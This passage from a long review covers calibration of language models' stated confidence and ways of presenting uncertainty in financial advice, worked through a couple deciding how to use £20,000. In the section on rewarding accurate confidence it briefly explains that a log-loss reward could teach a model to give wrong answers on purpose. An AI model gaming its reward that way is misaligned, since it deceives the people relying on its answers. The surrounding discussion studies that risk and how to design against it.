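In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their plans and then tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less than their accuracy did.

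One of the six sets is relevant to retirement planning. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age, then asked for a likely age at death and the probability that this guess was within a given number of years of the true age. They compared the answers with US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the models stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. A couple who planned their savings around the one-year figures would greatly overestimate how precisely they could know how long the money had to last.

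Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this set, with an average ECE of 3.7 points compared with 15.0 for the others. Some of them may have memorized the life tables, as an automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers from two models. Overconfidence on the hard questions remained after the researchers removed the suspect answers.

Models also appear to give many of these figures by default. The models without extended reasoning stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers about life expectancy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. Most wrong answers also came with high confidence. If an assistant says "90%" about nearly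 everything, the figure cannot help a household decide which parts of the advice to check.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's. Developers can present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure, which improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

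It is also unclear whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or just how hard a question looks. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems. If models know their own strengths, a model that says yes to a problem should do better on it than a model that says no. After adjusting for differences in overall performance, the researchers found almost no such relationship. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard but differed in how readily they said yes. A bank that sends each question to whichever model reports the highest confidence may therefore gain little. The study tested yes-or-no judgements about ability, so it doesn't rule out that a model can give a useful percentage for its confidence just after working through a problem.

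### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A lucky guess scores as high as a sound answer, and a confident error scores no lower than an admission of ignorance, so this scoring encourages guessing.

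Damani and colleagues measured the effect on the same small model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the training subject from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered its ECE there from 53 to 37 points. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 40 to 46 points. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model. Gains in accuracy can hide a model's overconfidence in the subjects it was trained on, while its overconfidence gets worse in other subjects.

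The repair adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the new reward is

c − (q − c)².

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, an average of 0.09. In general, a model that states the true probability p that its answer is right scores p² on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

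Not every penalty has this property. With log loss, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, while a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero. The model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

With the squared penalty, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 3 points on the training subject, and accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as with ordinary training. On the other subjects, ECE was 21 points, less than half the 46 points after ordinary training but still too high for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its ECE on the training subject only from 37 to 34 points.

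Reward training can only reinforce confidence figures that the model produces, so its effect is limited when the model keeps to habitual ones. Wang and colleagues therefore add a step before it. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They then train the model on an even spread of targets so that it starts reward training with a wider range of figures. This step, followed by the reward training described above, reduced ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points in mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on other subjects.

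Both repairs require access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have. They also require thousands of questions that software can mark, and there is no answer key for questions such as what a household should do with £20,000.

### Tests on financial material

Few studies have tested confidence in finance so far, especially for advice. In a search up to July 2026, Zhao and colleagues found 24 studies that used data to measure some form of uncertainty in financial AI systems. Only one concerned analysis, valuation or advice. Studies of financial decisions mostly covered trading and hedging, with little on lending.

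The test closest to the forecasts a household needs uses questions from prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces *KalshiBench*, a benchmark of 300 such questions. Every model tested was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12 points. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was the worst, at 39.5 points, even though its accuracy was comparable. This seems to conflict with the better results of reasoning models on life expectancy. Perhaps longer reasoning helps a model correct a calculation, but when information about the future is missing, it may only produce more arguments for the first guess.

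Calibration on analyst tasks varies with the model and the question. *Op-Fed* (2025) asked models to label passages from the US Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts and state their confidence. GPT-5 had an ECE of 20 points on labelling opinions and 14 on monetary policy, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano had 13 and 6. But in ConfidenceBench, the larger model had the lower error. *EconCausal* (2025) used token probabilities to test GPT-4o's calibration on whether a change in one economic variable raises or lowers another. Calibration was substantially worse when the right answer was "none" or "mixed", as it is for many questions about money.

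The best method for estimating confidence also varies by model and task. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) compared seven methods on five models that read financial charts and documents. No method came first in more than eight of the 20 combinations of model and task. A bank therefore has to test the model and method it plans to use on the kind of question it will ask.

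*ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research, requires a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer and compares it with accuracy. It does this only for questions with a verifiable answer, so the comparison leaves out the judgement involved in advising a particular client.

### One answer, several kinds of claim

Suppose the assistant tells the couple to pay off £6,000 on the card, keep £6,000 in cash and invest the remaining £8,000. That recommendation depends on claims of different kinds:

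| Claim | Kind | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The card charges 24% interest | Fact | The latest card statement |
| Clearing £6,000 saves about £1,440 in interest over a year | Calculation | Repeating the sum with the confirmed rate and balance |
| The £8,000 will probably be worth more in ten years | Forecast | A probability from a forecasting model, with its data and assumptions |
| Three months' spending is enough to keep in cash | Value judgement | The couple's own view of how much security they want while one of them retrains |

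A single "80% confident" could refer to any of these. The first two claims may be certain while the third is little better than a guess, and the fourth has no probability of being right until the couple decide what they want. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that, for financial systems in general, a single score cannot show whether the system should look up another document, check its reasoning, revise its forecast or recommend something else.

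Combining the claims into one figure does not solve this. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. That figure does not distinguish an error in the card's interest rate, which could be serious, from one in a passing remark, which might not matter. Claims in financial advice are also rarely independent. A wrong interest rate makes the saving wrong too, and may change which debt the couple should pay first.

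Stating confidence separately for each claim is a partial remedy. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that split a financial answer into small claims, compare each with retrieved documents, and flag or revise any that the documents don't support. The documents must also be current, since last year's savings rate cannot support this year's choice. Software can repeat calculations to check them, and the assistant can give each forecast its own probability and time horizon. It can put value judgements to the couple as questions, without a percentage.

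Language models can also make mistakes when they check financial statements. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models could find errors that researchers had planted in the statements of 43 large US companies. Under the original instructions, some models raised no false alarms on correct statements, but others flagged nearly all of them, and a household would soon learn to ignore such warnings.

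A recommendation needs to be checked separately from the claims behind it, because a model may not act on the confidence it states. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines this problem. An assistant might put the chance of a good return at 55% and still recommend investing every spare pound. Checking each claim also won't reveal a missing one. All four claims in the table could be sound, and the advice could still be poor because the assistant never asked when the couple would lose one of their two salaries.

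## Turning a financial question into a set of options

An assistant is less likely to overlook the lost salary if it works through the couple's situation before proposing anything. It can first establish their goals, their constraints and how much they could afford to lose. It can then list the possible uses of the money, drop any that are clearly worse than another, and estimate how the rest might turn out. It should also show which assumption would change the ranking. The couple then decide which goals matter most.

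### From the question to the candidates

The assistant needs dates and amounts: when the salary would stop, how long the retraining lasts, what the couple spend each month, and whether their lender charges for overpaying the mortgage. It also needs to know how much risk they are willing to take and how much they can afford to take, given their income, their savings and how soon they need the money. Asking "If the £20,000 fell to £14,000 during the course, what would you have to give up?" covers both, whereas "Are you cautious or adventurous?" covers only willingness.

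The options should include doing nothing, since that is what happens if the couple cannot agree. Here it means leaving the money in a current account that pays no interest. The couple could also split the money, or wait, keeping all of it in a savings account until they know whether one of them will retrain.

An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Doing nothing is dominated if a savings account pays 3% with the same access and protection. Keeping £6,000 in that account instead of paying off credit card debt at 24% is almost dominated. It costs the couple about £1,260 a year in net interest, but they would still have cash if the card company cut their limit. An assistant that leaves this option out should explain why.

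Dominated options do harm if they stay on the list, because some people choose them. Ayres and Curtis (2015), in *Beyond Diversification*, examined 3,534 American 401(k) plans, workplace pensions in which employees choose from a menu of funds. They counted a fund as dominated if an ideal portfolio would hold almost none of it and it charged much more than similar funds. In 2010, 52% of the plans offered at least one dominated fund, and in those plans such funds held 11.5% of the money. Courts had tended to excuse these menus if they also contained good funds. Ayres and Curtis object that many people spread their savings across the funds on offer, so adding a bad one predictably leaves some of them worse off.

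### The £20,000 over ten years

Clearing the card is an easy decision, but choosing between overpaying the mortgage and investing in an equity fund, which holds company shares, is harder. The figures below are illustrative, apply the whole £20,000 to each option, and leave out tax, fees and inflation. If the couple had £8,000 left after clearing the card and setting cash aside, every amount would be two-fifths as large and every percentage would stay the same.

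Suppose the mortgage charges 4.5% throughout and has more than ten years to run. Overpaying reduces the interest, and if the couple keep their monthly payments the same, the saved interest pays off more of the debt. After ten years they owe less by

£20,000 × 1.045¹⁰ ≈ £31,100.

For the fund, assume a log-normal outcome, which means that the logarithm of the final value follows a bell curve. The value can never fall below zero, and large gains can exceed any possible loss. The median is £32,000 and annual volatility, the typical spread of yearly returns, is 16%. If each year's return is independent of the last, the spread over ten years is 0.16 × √10 ≈ 0.506. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point,

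P(fund beats repayment) = Φ(ln(32,000/31,059)/0.506) ≈ 52%,

P(fund ends below £20,000) = Φ(ln(20,000/32,000)/0.506) ≈ 18%.

Multiplying and dividing the median by e^(1.28 × 0.506), or about 1.91, gives a range of £16,700 to £61,200 that contains 80% of outcomes.

| Use of the £20,000 | Median after ten years | 80% range | Chance of ending below £20,000 | Access to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
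| Savings account at 3% | £26,900 | Fixed by assumption | 0% | Immediate |
| Overpay the mortgage | £31,100 | Fixed by assumption | 0% | Difficult |
| Equity fund | £32,000 | £16,700 to £61,200 | 18% | Within days, at the market price |
| Half to the mortgage, half to the fund | £31,500 | £23,900 to £46,100 | Under 1% | Half within days |

When the fund falls short of repayment, it ends on average at about £21,800, £9,200 less than repayment would have given the couple. When it does better, it averages about £49,600, £18,500 more than repayment. If an assistant summarised this only as "the fund is better, 52% confident", the couple might conclude that it hardly matters which option they choose.

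The 52% figure also barely changes with the fund's risk. If volatility were 8% instead of 16%, the fund would beat repayment in 55% of cases, but its chance of ending below £20,000 would drop from 18% to 3%. The half-and-half plan beats repayment in the same 52% of cases as the fund, because it comes out ahead whenever the fund does. The couple have to decide whether a higher average outcome, £36,400 instead of £31,100, is worth an 18% chance of ending with less than they started with. They also have to consider whether they may need the money sooner.

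### Which assumption changes the ranking

The assistant can change one assumption at a time and see whether the order of the options changes.

| Change | Fund beats repayment | Fund ends below £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 18% |
| The fund charges 0.3% a year | 50% | 19% |
| The mortgage costs 5.5% | 45% | 18% |
| The fund's median growth is 3% a year, not 4.8% | 39% | 28% |

A charge of 0.3% a year would remove the fund's lead. The fund's growth rate matters more, and it is the assumption the couple are least able to check. An honest summary would be that the fund leads only if its typical growth stays above 4.5% a year after fees.

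The best option also depends on when they need the money. If they need it after three years, the fund has about a 31% chance of being worth less than £20,000, and they may be unable to get a mortgage overpayment back. The savings account could then be the best choice, even though it ranks last on the ten-year figures.

A language model that chooses for the couple has to assume how much they value security. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models, all now superseded, financial questions that people in 53 countries had already answered. The models generally chose between lotteries by average payoff and gave little weight to risk. A model that chose this way here would pick the fund for its £36,400 average. But a couple who would have to abandon the retraining after a large loss could reasonably choose repayment.

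### Advice based on a few details

A language model can mention every detail in a client's profile and still base its recommendation on one or two. Ross and Lo (2026) call this heuristic collapse in *One Size Fits None*. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, risk tolerance and other characteristics varied independently. Then they asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money among 20 investment products.

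To find out which client details influenced the allocations, Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict the allocations from those details. For the share put into equities, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the full GPT-5.4. They also measured concentration by squaring each detail's share of the weight and adding the results, so a score of 1 means one detail carries all the weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on equities, and the newer language models generally had lower concentration. For instance, GPT-5.4's cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets, which carried 30% of the weight.

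Web search helped unevenly. The models almost never searched when search was optional, so the researchers required it. The weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocation then fell from 82% to 42%, but for equities it fell only from 88% to 81%. Search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. Without search, 89% to 100% of the allocations were multiples of 5%, much like the habitual figures that models give for their confidence.

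Risk tolerance should carry a lot of weight, and there is no agreed correct portfolio to compare the answers with. The invented clients also include unlikely combinations of age and wealth, and the models could not ask questions. Still, the result points to a danger for this household, who may get a portfolio meant for people with two secure salaries if they describe themselves as adventurous. A bank can test its own assistant for this by changing one detail, such as the date the salary stops, and checking whether the advice changes.

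### Advice repeated over a lifetime

Small differences in advice add up if people follow it for decades. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had 1,000 American adults write prompts that described their finances and asked how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22. For each simulated year, they took a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. Pay, employment and market returns then changed at random before the next year's prompt.

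Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to what economists recommend. A third of respondents held no equities, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. When the simulation had them follow the advice, nearly everyone invested in equities, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 by age 30.

The advice was worse at handling a lost income. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half and the recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even though they had savings to draw on. This matters for a couple planning to live on one salary. A structured prompt that gave the person's full finances and asked for professional life-cycle planning reduced the problem, which supports collecting the details before asking for advice.

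What people asked also affected the results. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with prompts from different groups while keeping pay, employment and market returns the same. Prompts from women led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than prompts from men, mainly because the model recommended a lower share of equities. Prompts from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less than prompts from those who had, almost entirely because of lower saving.

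To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of gender itself, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. When a woman wrote the prompt, the recommended share in diversified equities fell by 0.96 percentage points in a single year, and the female label reduced it by another 0.54. A lower share may suit a woman whose prompt asks for safer investments, but that cannot justify the effect of the label, because the rest of the prompt was identical.

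The recommended equity share also varied by chance, typically by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation) when the researchers submitted the same prompts five times. The main patterns also appeared with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. However, the simulation assumes that people do exactly what the model recommends, and it leaves out decisions about housing and credit, so it cannot be used to judge whether this couple should overpay their mortgage.

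### Order, defaults and omissions

An assistant can describe every option accurately and still influence the choice by how it arranges them. This can happen unintentionally, though researchers have also tested chatbots built to steer people.

Pension menus show how much the order of options matters. Doellman, Itzkowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Alphabeticity Bias in 401(k) Investing*, estimated that moving a fund up ten places, to the top of an alphabetical menu, would raise the money invested in it by about 20%. The same fund also received more money in plans that listed it higher, so fund quality cannot explain the whole effect. *How ‘Alphabeticity Bias’ in 401(k)s Hurts Outcomes*, in 401(k) Specialist, reports that even finance professionals showed the bias. The article also describes a remedy. Listing the cheapest funds first would cut the average annual charge of the first four equity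 funds from 0.90% to 0.62%.

Language models also show order effects. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools and found that, when two descriptions were identical, two of the models favoured the first-listed tool by 72 percentage points. Claude favoured the second in trials with neutral descriptions. A developer who uses a model to shortlist financial options should therefore run the comparison in several orders and check that the same options make the shortlist each time.

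Defaults can be even stronger. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly enrolled some employees in Afghanistan in a savings account they could leave. This raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. The researchers attribute the effect largely to a preference for the present and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. An assistant that prepares a transfer for the couple to confirm relies on the same reluctance to work through the alternatives.

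The people who stay with a default can also be those it suits least. Laibson and Beshears (2025) studied a pension with a default contribution of 12% of income. This was probably a poor choice for employees, because the employer matched only contributions above 12%. A quarter of employees were still at the default a year after joining. The average income of this group was about a third lower than expected from the usual link between pay and contributions.

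Initial take-up can exaggerate the long-term benefit of a default. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found that, in more than 100 American plans and a British survey panel, the gains from automatic enrolment shrank between the first and third years, though savings became more equal. *Smaller than We Thought?*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, estimated the long-run effect of automatic enrolment at only 0.6% of income, after allowing for people who change jobs and withdraw their savings.

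Making the list of options longer does not protect people from being steered. Adding a riskier option can make the next riskiest look moderate, which economists call the compromise effect. If the assistant added cryptocurrency to the couple's list, for example, the equity fund might look like the sensible middle choice. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) cites evidence that added options have less influence in larger menus. But Doellman and colleagues found that the order of funds has a larger effect when there are more of them, and *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) cites an experiment in which people took the default more often when the menu was larger.

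Omissions are the hardest to notice. Without the half-and-half plan, the couple would have to choose between no market risk and an 18% chance of ending below £20,000. An unbalanced menu can also skew the choice. CFA Institute research found that the typical 401(k) menu has close to 12 equity options but only about 4.5 bond funds. Someone who spread their money evenly across those funds would have about 73% in equities without having decided to.

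Whoever chooses the options may also profit from them. *It Pays to Set the Menu* (2015) describes fund companies that help design pension menus while managing funds that could appear on them. A general-purpose assistant also chooses which options to present. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, high-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of answers but only 3.5% of prompts, and 7% of answers named a Vanguard product. Many of these suggestions may be good, but the user can't see which alternatives the model left out.

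### One recommendation or several options

The case for a single recommendation is that people often do not work through a list of options. They may put off the decision or choose the first option listed. In the life-cycle simulation, following even imperfect advice would have left many people with larger savings and better-diversified investments. A clear instruction to pay off the card could save this couple £1,440 in interest over a year, while a balanced discussion of five options might lead them to do nothing.

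Offering several options is better than making one recommendation when the ranking depends on goals the assistant doesn't know. A single recommendation then has to include somebody's judgement about security, and the evidence on heuristic collapse suggests that this judgement may amount to one answer about risk tolerance. Asking more questions reduces the problem but won't remove it if the couple disagree or haven't yet decided.

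So the assistant should recommend one action when it is best under any reasonable set of goals, and otherwise offer a few options. *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (Reuter, 2024) discusses defaults customised to the individual as a middle way for pensions. Advice can do something similar by attaching a condition to each recommendation. For this couple, that could mean clearing the card now and keeping enough cash to cover the course. For the rest of the money, overpaying the mortgage suits them if they could not accept ending with less than they put in. The fund suits them if they could leave the money alone for ten years and live with a loss. The split suits them if they want some growth with much less chance of a loss. The assistant should present these options without preselecting one, and state the rule behind their order, such as smallest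 possible loss first.

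## Ways of showing confidence to a decision-maker

Even when the list of options is fair, the couple still has to interpret the forecasts. An assistant can present the equity fund's ten-year forecast in different ways, and each makes some mistakes more likely than others.

### One forecast in eight formats

| Format | What the couple would see | What they may miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "18% chance of ending below £20,000" | How large the loss could be; a hurried reader may take 18% for the amount lost |
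| Frequency | "The fund ends below £20,000 in 18 of 100 possible futures" | How large the loss could be |
| Verbal label | "A loss is unlikely" | What probability the writer meant by "unlikely" |
| Coloured band | Amber, for medium risk | How close the fund is to red, and who drew the line |
| Interval | "80% of outcomes lie between £16,700 and £61,200" | Amounts outside the range may look impossible |
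| Prediction set | "A gain smaller than the mortgage option's, or a larger one" | A loss, which has dropped off the list |
| Outcome distribution | Twenty dots, each for an equally likely result | Small differences in probability |
| Simulated experience | A button that draws one possible result at a time | Results that happen not to come up |

Percentages are the most useful format for anyone who needs to calculate. A loan officer can compare a 12% default risk directly with the bank's break-even point. But people don't always weigh probabilities accurately. By the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's estimates for gains, people treat a 90% chance roughly as they should treat a 71% chance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the displayed figures to allow for such distortions. An exact correction would show almost 99%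 instead of 90%. The reader might then act more sensibly, but the figure would no longer be calibrated, and a loan officer who kept records would find that one in ten of the "99%" predictions was wrong.

When confidence is expressed only in words, readers have to guess the probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers understood phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, such as "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Readers took such phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50%. Adding the numerical range beside the phrase helped, and an assistant can easily do the same.

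Coloured bands can make similar risks look different when they fall on either side of a boundary. Graeber, Roth and Sammon, in *Coarse categories in a complex world*, study news that combines a number with a category, such as a company's earnings and whether they beat expectations. They argue that people rely more on the category when a decision is harder, so they react strongly at its threshold and weakly to differences within it. Suppose a lender's amber band runs from a 10% to a 30% chance of default. A busy officer may treat 9% and 11% as very different, and 11% and 25% as much the same. If the lender breaks even at 16.7%, the loans at 9% and 11% are both worth making and the one at 25% is not.

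The designer's choice of coverage for an interval matters as much as the forecast. The 80% range for the fund starts at £16,700, so the couple can see that they might lose money. The 50% range is also correct, but it runs from about £22,700 to £45,000 and includes no losses.

### Prediction sets in people's hands

A prediction set can leave out a possible loss in the same way. The fund has a 52% chance of beating the mortgage option, a 30% chance of a smaller gain and an 18% chance of ending below £20,000. The first two add up to 82%, so an 80% prediction set, the shortest list of outcomes with at least an 80% chance of including the true one, leaves out the loss.

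*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on whether prediction sets help people. The 450 participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, the emotion in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw prediction sets that were shorter when the model was more certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

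In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the varying sets than with fixed lists of three, but they were not consistently faster. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% compared with 55.4%. Participants chose from the varying sets about as often as the sets contained the right answer, which suggests they had a good sense of when to look elsewhere.

Much of the benefit seems to come from sets with only one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that produced fewer of these sets, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%. The model's first choice was more accurate than the assisted participants on two of the three tasks, with 67.2% accuracy on emotions. The experiment shows that sets can help people, but on those two tasks a firm interested only in accuracy would have done better to use the model alone.

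Loans are a harder case because there are only two possible answers. The earlier model gives 800 applicants a 5% risk of default and the other 200 a 30% risk. If the lender computes prediction sets from these 1,000 cases at 90% coverage, the first group gets "repay" and the second gets "repay or default". The officer can't tell from the second set whether the risk is 30%, which may be too high to lend at, or 12%, which may be fine.

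*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines one natural rule, which is to pick the action whose prediction set has the least bad worst case. An officer who followed this rule would refuse everyone whose set includes default. At 90% coverage, the officer would refuse the 200 riskier applicants, which is the profitable policy when the bank breaks even at 20%. But at 97% coverage every set becomes "repay or default", so the officer would refuse all 1,000. Under the same rule, the couple would choose the mortgage over the fund unless the fund's range were so narrow that it covered less than 5% of outcomes. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for a better rule by minimising expected loss under the worst distribution of outcomes that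 fits the coverage guarantee. This approach also accounts for outcomes outside the set.

The newest paper, *Should I stay or should I show?* (September 2026), examines when to show people a set of possible labels at all. It reuses data from an experiment in which people sorted noisy images into 16 categories. For each image, 16 people had each seen a set of a different size, from one label to all 16. The researchers can therefore look up how someone responded to a set of any size without running a new experiment. However, they have only one response for each image and set size, and labelling a noisy image is very different from approving a loan.

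### Distributions and simulated returns

A quantile dot plot divides a forecast into equally likely results and draws a dot for each. Here is the fund forecast with 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance:

| Value after ten years | Possible results |
|---|---|
| £10,000 to £20,000 | ● ● ● ● |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | ● ● ● ● ● |
| £30,000 to £40,000 | ● ● ● ● |
| £40,000 to £50,000 | ● ● ● |
| £50,000 to £60,000 | ● ● |
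| £60,000 to £70,000 | ● |
| £70,000 to £80,000 | |
| £80,000 to £90,000 | ● |

The couple can count the losses and see how far the gains spread. The dots are somewhat less precise than a percentage, since an 18% chance is rounded to four in 20.

The best evidence for dot plots comes from Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), who paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. People who saw 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who were shown no information about uncertainty. However, bus passengers get many chances to learn from their mistakes, while the couple will make this investment only once.

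Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008), in *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, had working adults build the distribution of retirement wealth they wanted by arranging markers on a screen. Market conditions and the amount invested limited what participants could build, so they could not ask for high returns without risk. The researchers report that the method was reliable and had some predictive value. With this method, this couple could choose between sets of outcomes instead of saying whether they are "cautious" or "adventurous".

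Simulated experience lets people draw results from a forecast one at a time. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) compared written figures, this kind of sampling, graphs and a tool that combined all three. People who used the combined tool put more money into a risky fund. They also recalled its expected return and chance of loss more accurately, and were no less satisfied with their results. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) found that simulation improved people's understanding of investment products and led them to reconsider their choices.

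Taking more risk is an improvement only if people were too afraid of losses before. The better recall suggests that some were. But a couple about to lose a salary may have good reason to be cautious, and a vivid simulation could make them forget that reason.

Experience can also lead people to take less risk. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016) had people invest in a simulated market based on Spanish share prices. Those who had lived through its ups and downs took less risk than those who had seen the same history in a graph. This may differ from Kaufmann and colleagues' result because their participants experienced independent draws from a forecast rather than a market moving through time.

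Chance also affects what the couple see. If they draw five results from the fund forecast, they have a 38% chance of never seeing a loss, compared with 2% if they draw 20. A designer could make sure they see all four losses before they decide by showing them all 20 dots above, one at a time in random order.

### A simple label for loan specialists

All these formats try to give people a fuller picture of the uncertainty. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) instead tests whether people decide better with less detail. Coarsening means replacing a detailed score with a few categories. "Calibrated" here means that the boundary between categories is chosen carefully, not that the score matches observed frequencies.

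In one experiment, about 150 US loan officers, underwriters and processors, with an average of 12 years' experience, reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications. Each application showed the applicant's income, age, time in their job and credit scores. Participants approved or refused each loan and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. After ten practice cases, they made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI help, and in another they saw an AI model's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold, which was 30, 50 or 70 depending on the condition.

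| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full score | 69.8% |
| Application and "above/below 30" | 68.8% |
| Application and "above/below 50" | 73.8% |
| Application and "above/below 70" | 66.6% |

Decisions made with the label at 50 were 4 percentage points more accurate than those made with the full score and 6 points more accurate than those made with no AI. They were also about 7% faster than decisions made with the full score, saving around three seconds per application. The full score's lead over no AI was not statistically significant. The labels at 30 and 70 did no better than the full score, so simplicity alone can't explain the result.

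The four-point gain is uncertain. Its standard error of 1.7 points gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points, and the estimate falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications people saw. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and even the specialists with the best label were right only 8 percentage points more often.

### How less information can lead to better decisions

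Suppose an officer estimates a 30% chance of repayment, while the model's estimate is 60%. In this experiment the specialists' judgement added nothing to the model's prediction, so the best estimate is 60% and the officer should approve. But an officer who gives both estimates equal weight arrives at 45% and refuses.

If the officer sees only "above 50" instead of the score, they can't tell whether it is 51% or 99%. If scores above 50 average 80%, the officer combines 30% with 80%, gets 55% and approves. The label makes a weak recommendation look stronger by grouping it with strong ones. The table assumes that this officer always averages the two opinions and that scores below 50 average 24%.

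| Officer's estimate | Model's score | Best decision | With the full score | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | Approve | 45%, refuse | 55%, approve |
| 70% | 40% | Refuse | 55%, approve | 47%, refuse |
| 30% | 96% | Approve | 63%, approve | 55%, approve |
| 10% | 96% | Approve | 53%, approve | 45%, refuse |

The label corrects the first two decisions and leaves the third unchanged, but it worsens the fourth because the officer needed to see how strong the score was. Replacing the score with a coarser label therefore helps only if cases like the first two outnumber cases like the fourth.

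Dreyfuss and Hoong's data fit this explanation. The specialists generally approved applicants when their own final estimate was above 50%, so most mistakes came from how they formed the estimate. With the full score, they gave their own reading too much weight. With the label at 50, they typically followed the model when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and overrode it outside that range. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

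Their theory also explains where to put the boundary. If a person already combines the two sources perfectly, the full score is best. If not, and the designer knows the person's own estimate for each case, some two-category label will always do better than the full score. Designers rarely know that estimate. They then have to consider how moving the boundary changes both the recommendations and the group of people willing to follow them. When the second effect is small and the people who follow are similar to everyone else, the best boundary is close to the point at which someone with only the score would break even. In terms of the chance of repayment, that point is

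loss from a default / (loss from a default + gain from a repaid loan).

The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct refusals equally, so its boundary was a 50% chance of repayment. A real lender should not copy this boundary. The earlier £10,000 loan breaks even at a 16.7% risk of default, so its boundary is about an 83% chance of repayment. With a 50% boundary, the bank would give a favourable label to applicants with a 60% chance of repayment, and should expect to lose £1,680 on each.

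### Better compliance or better judgement

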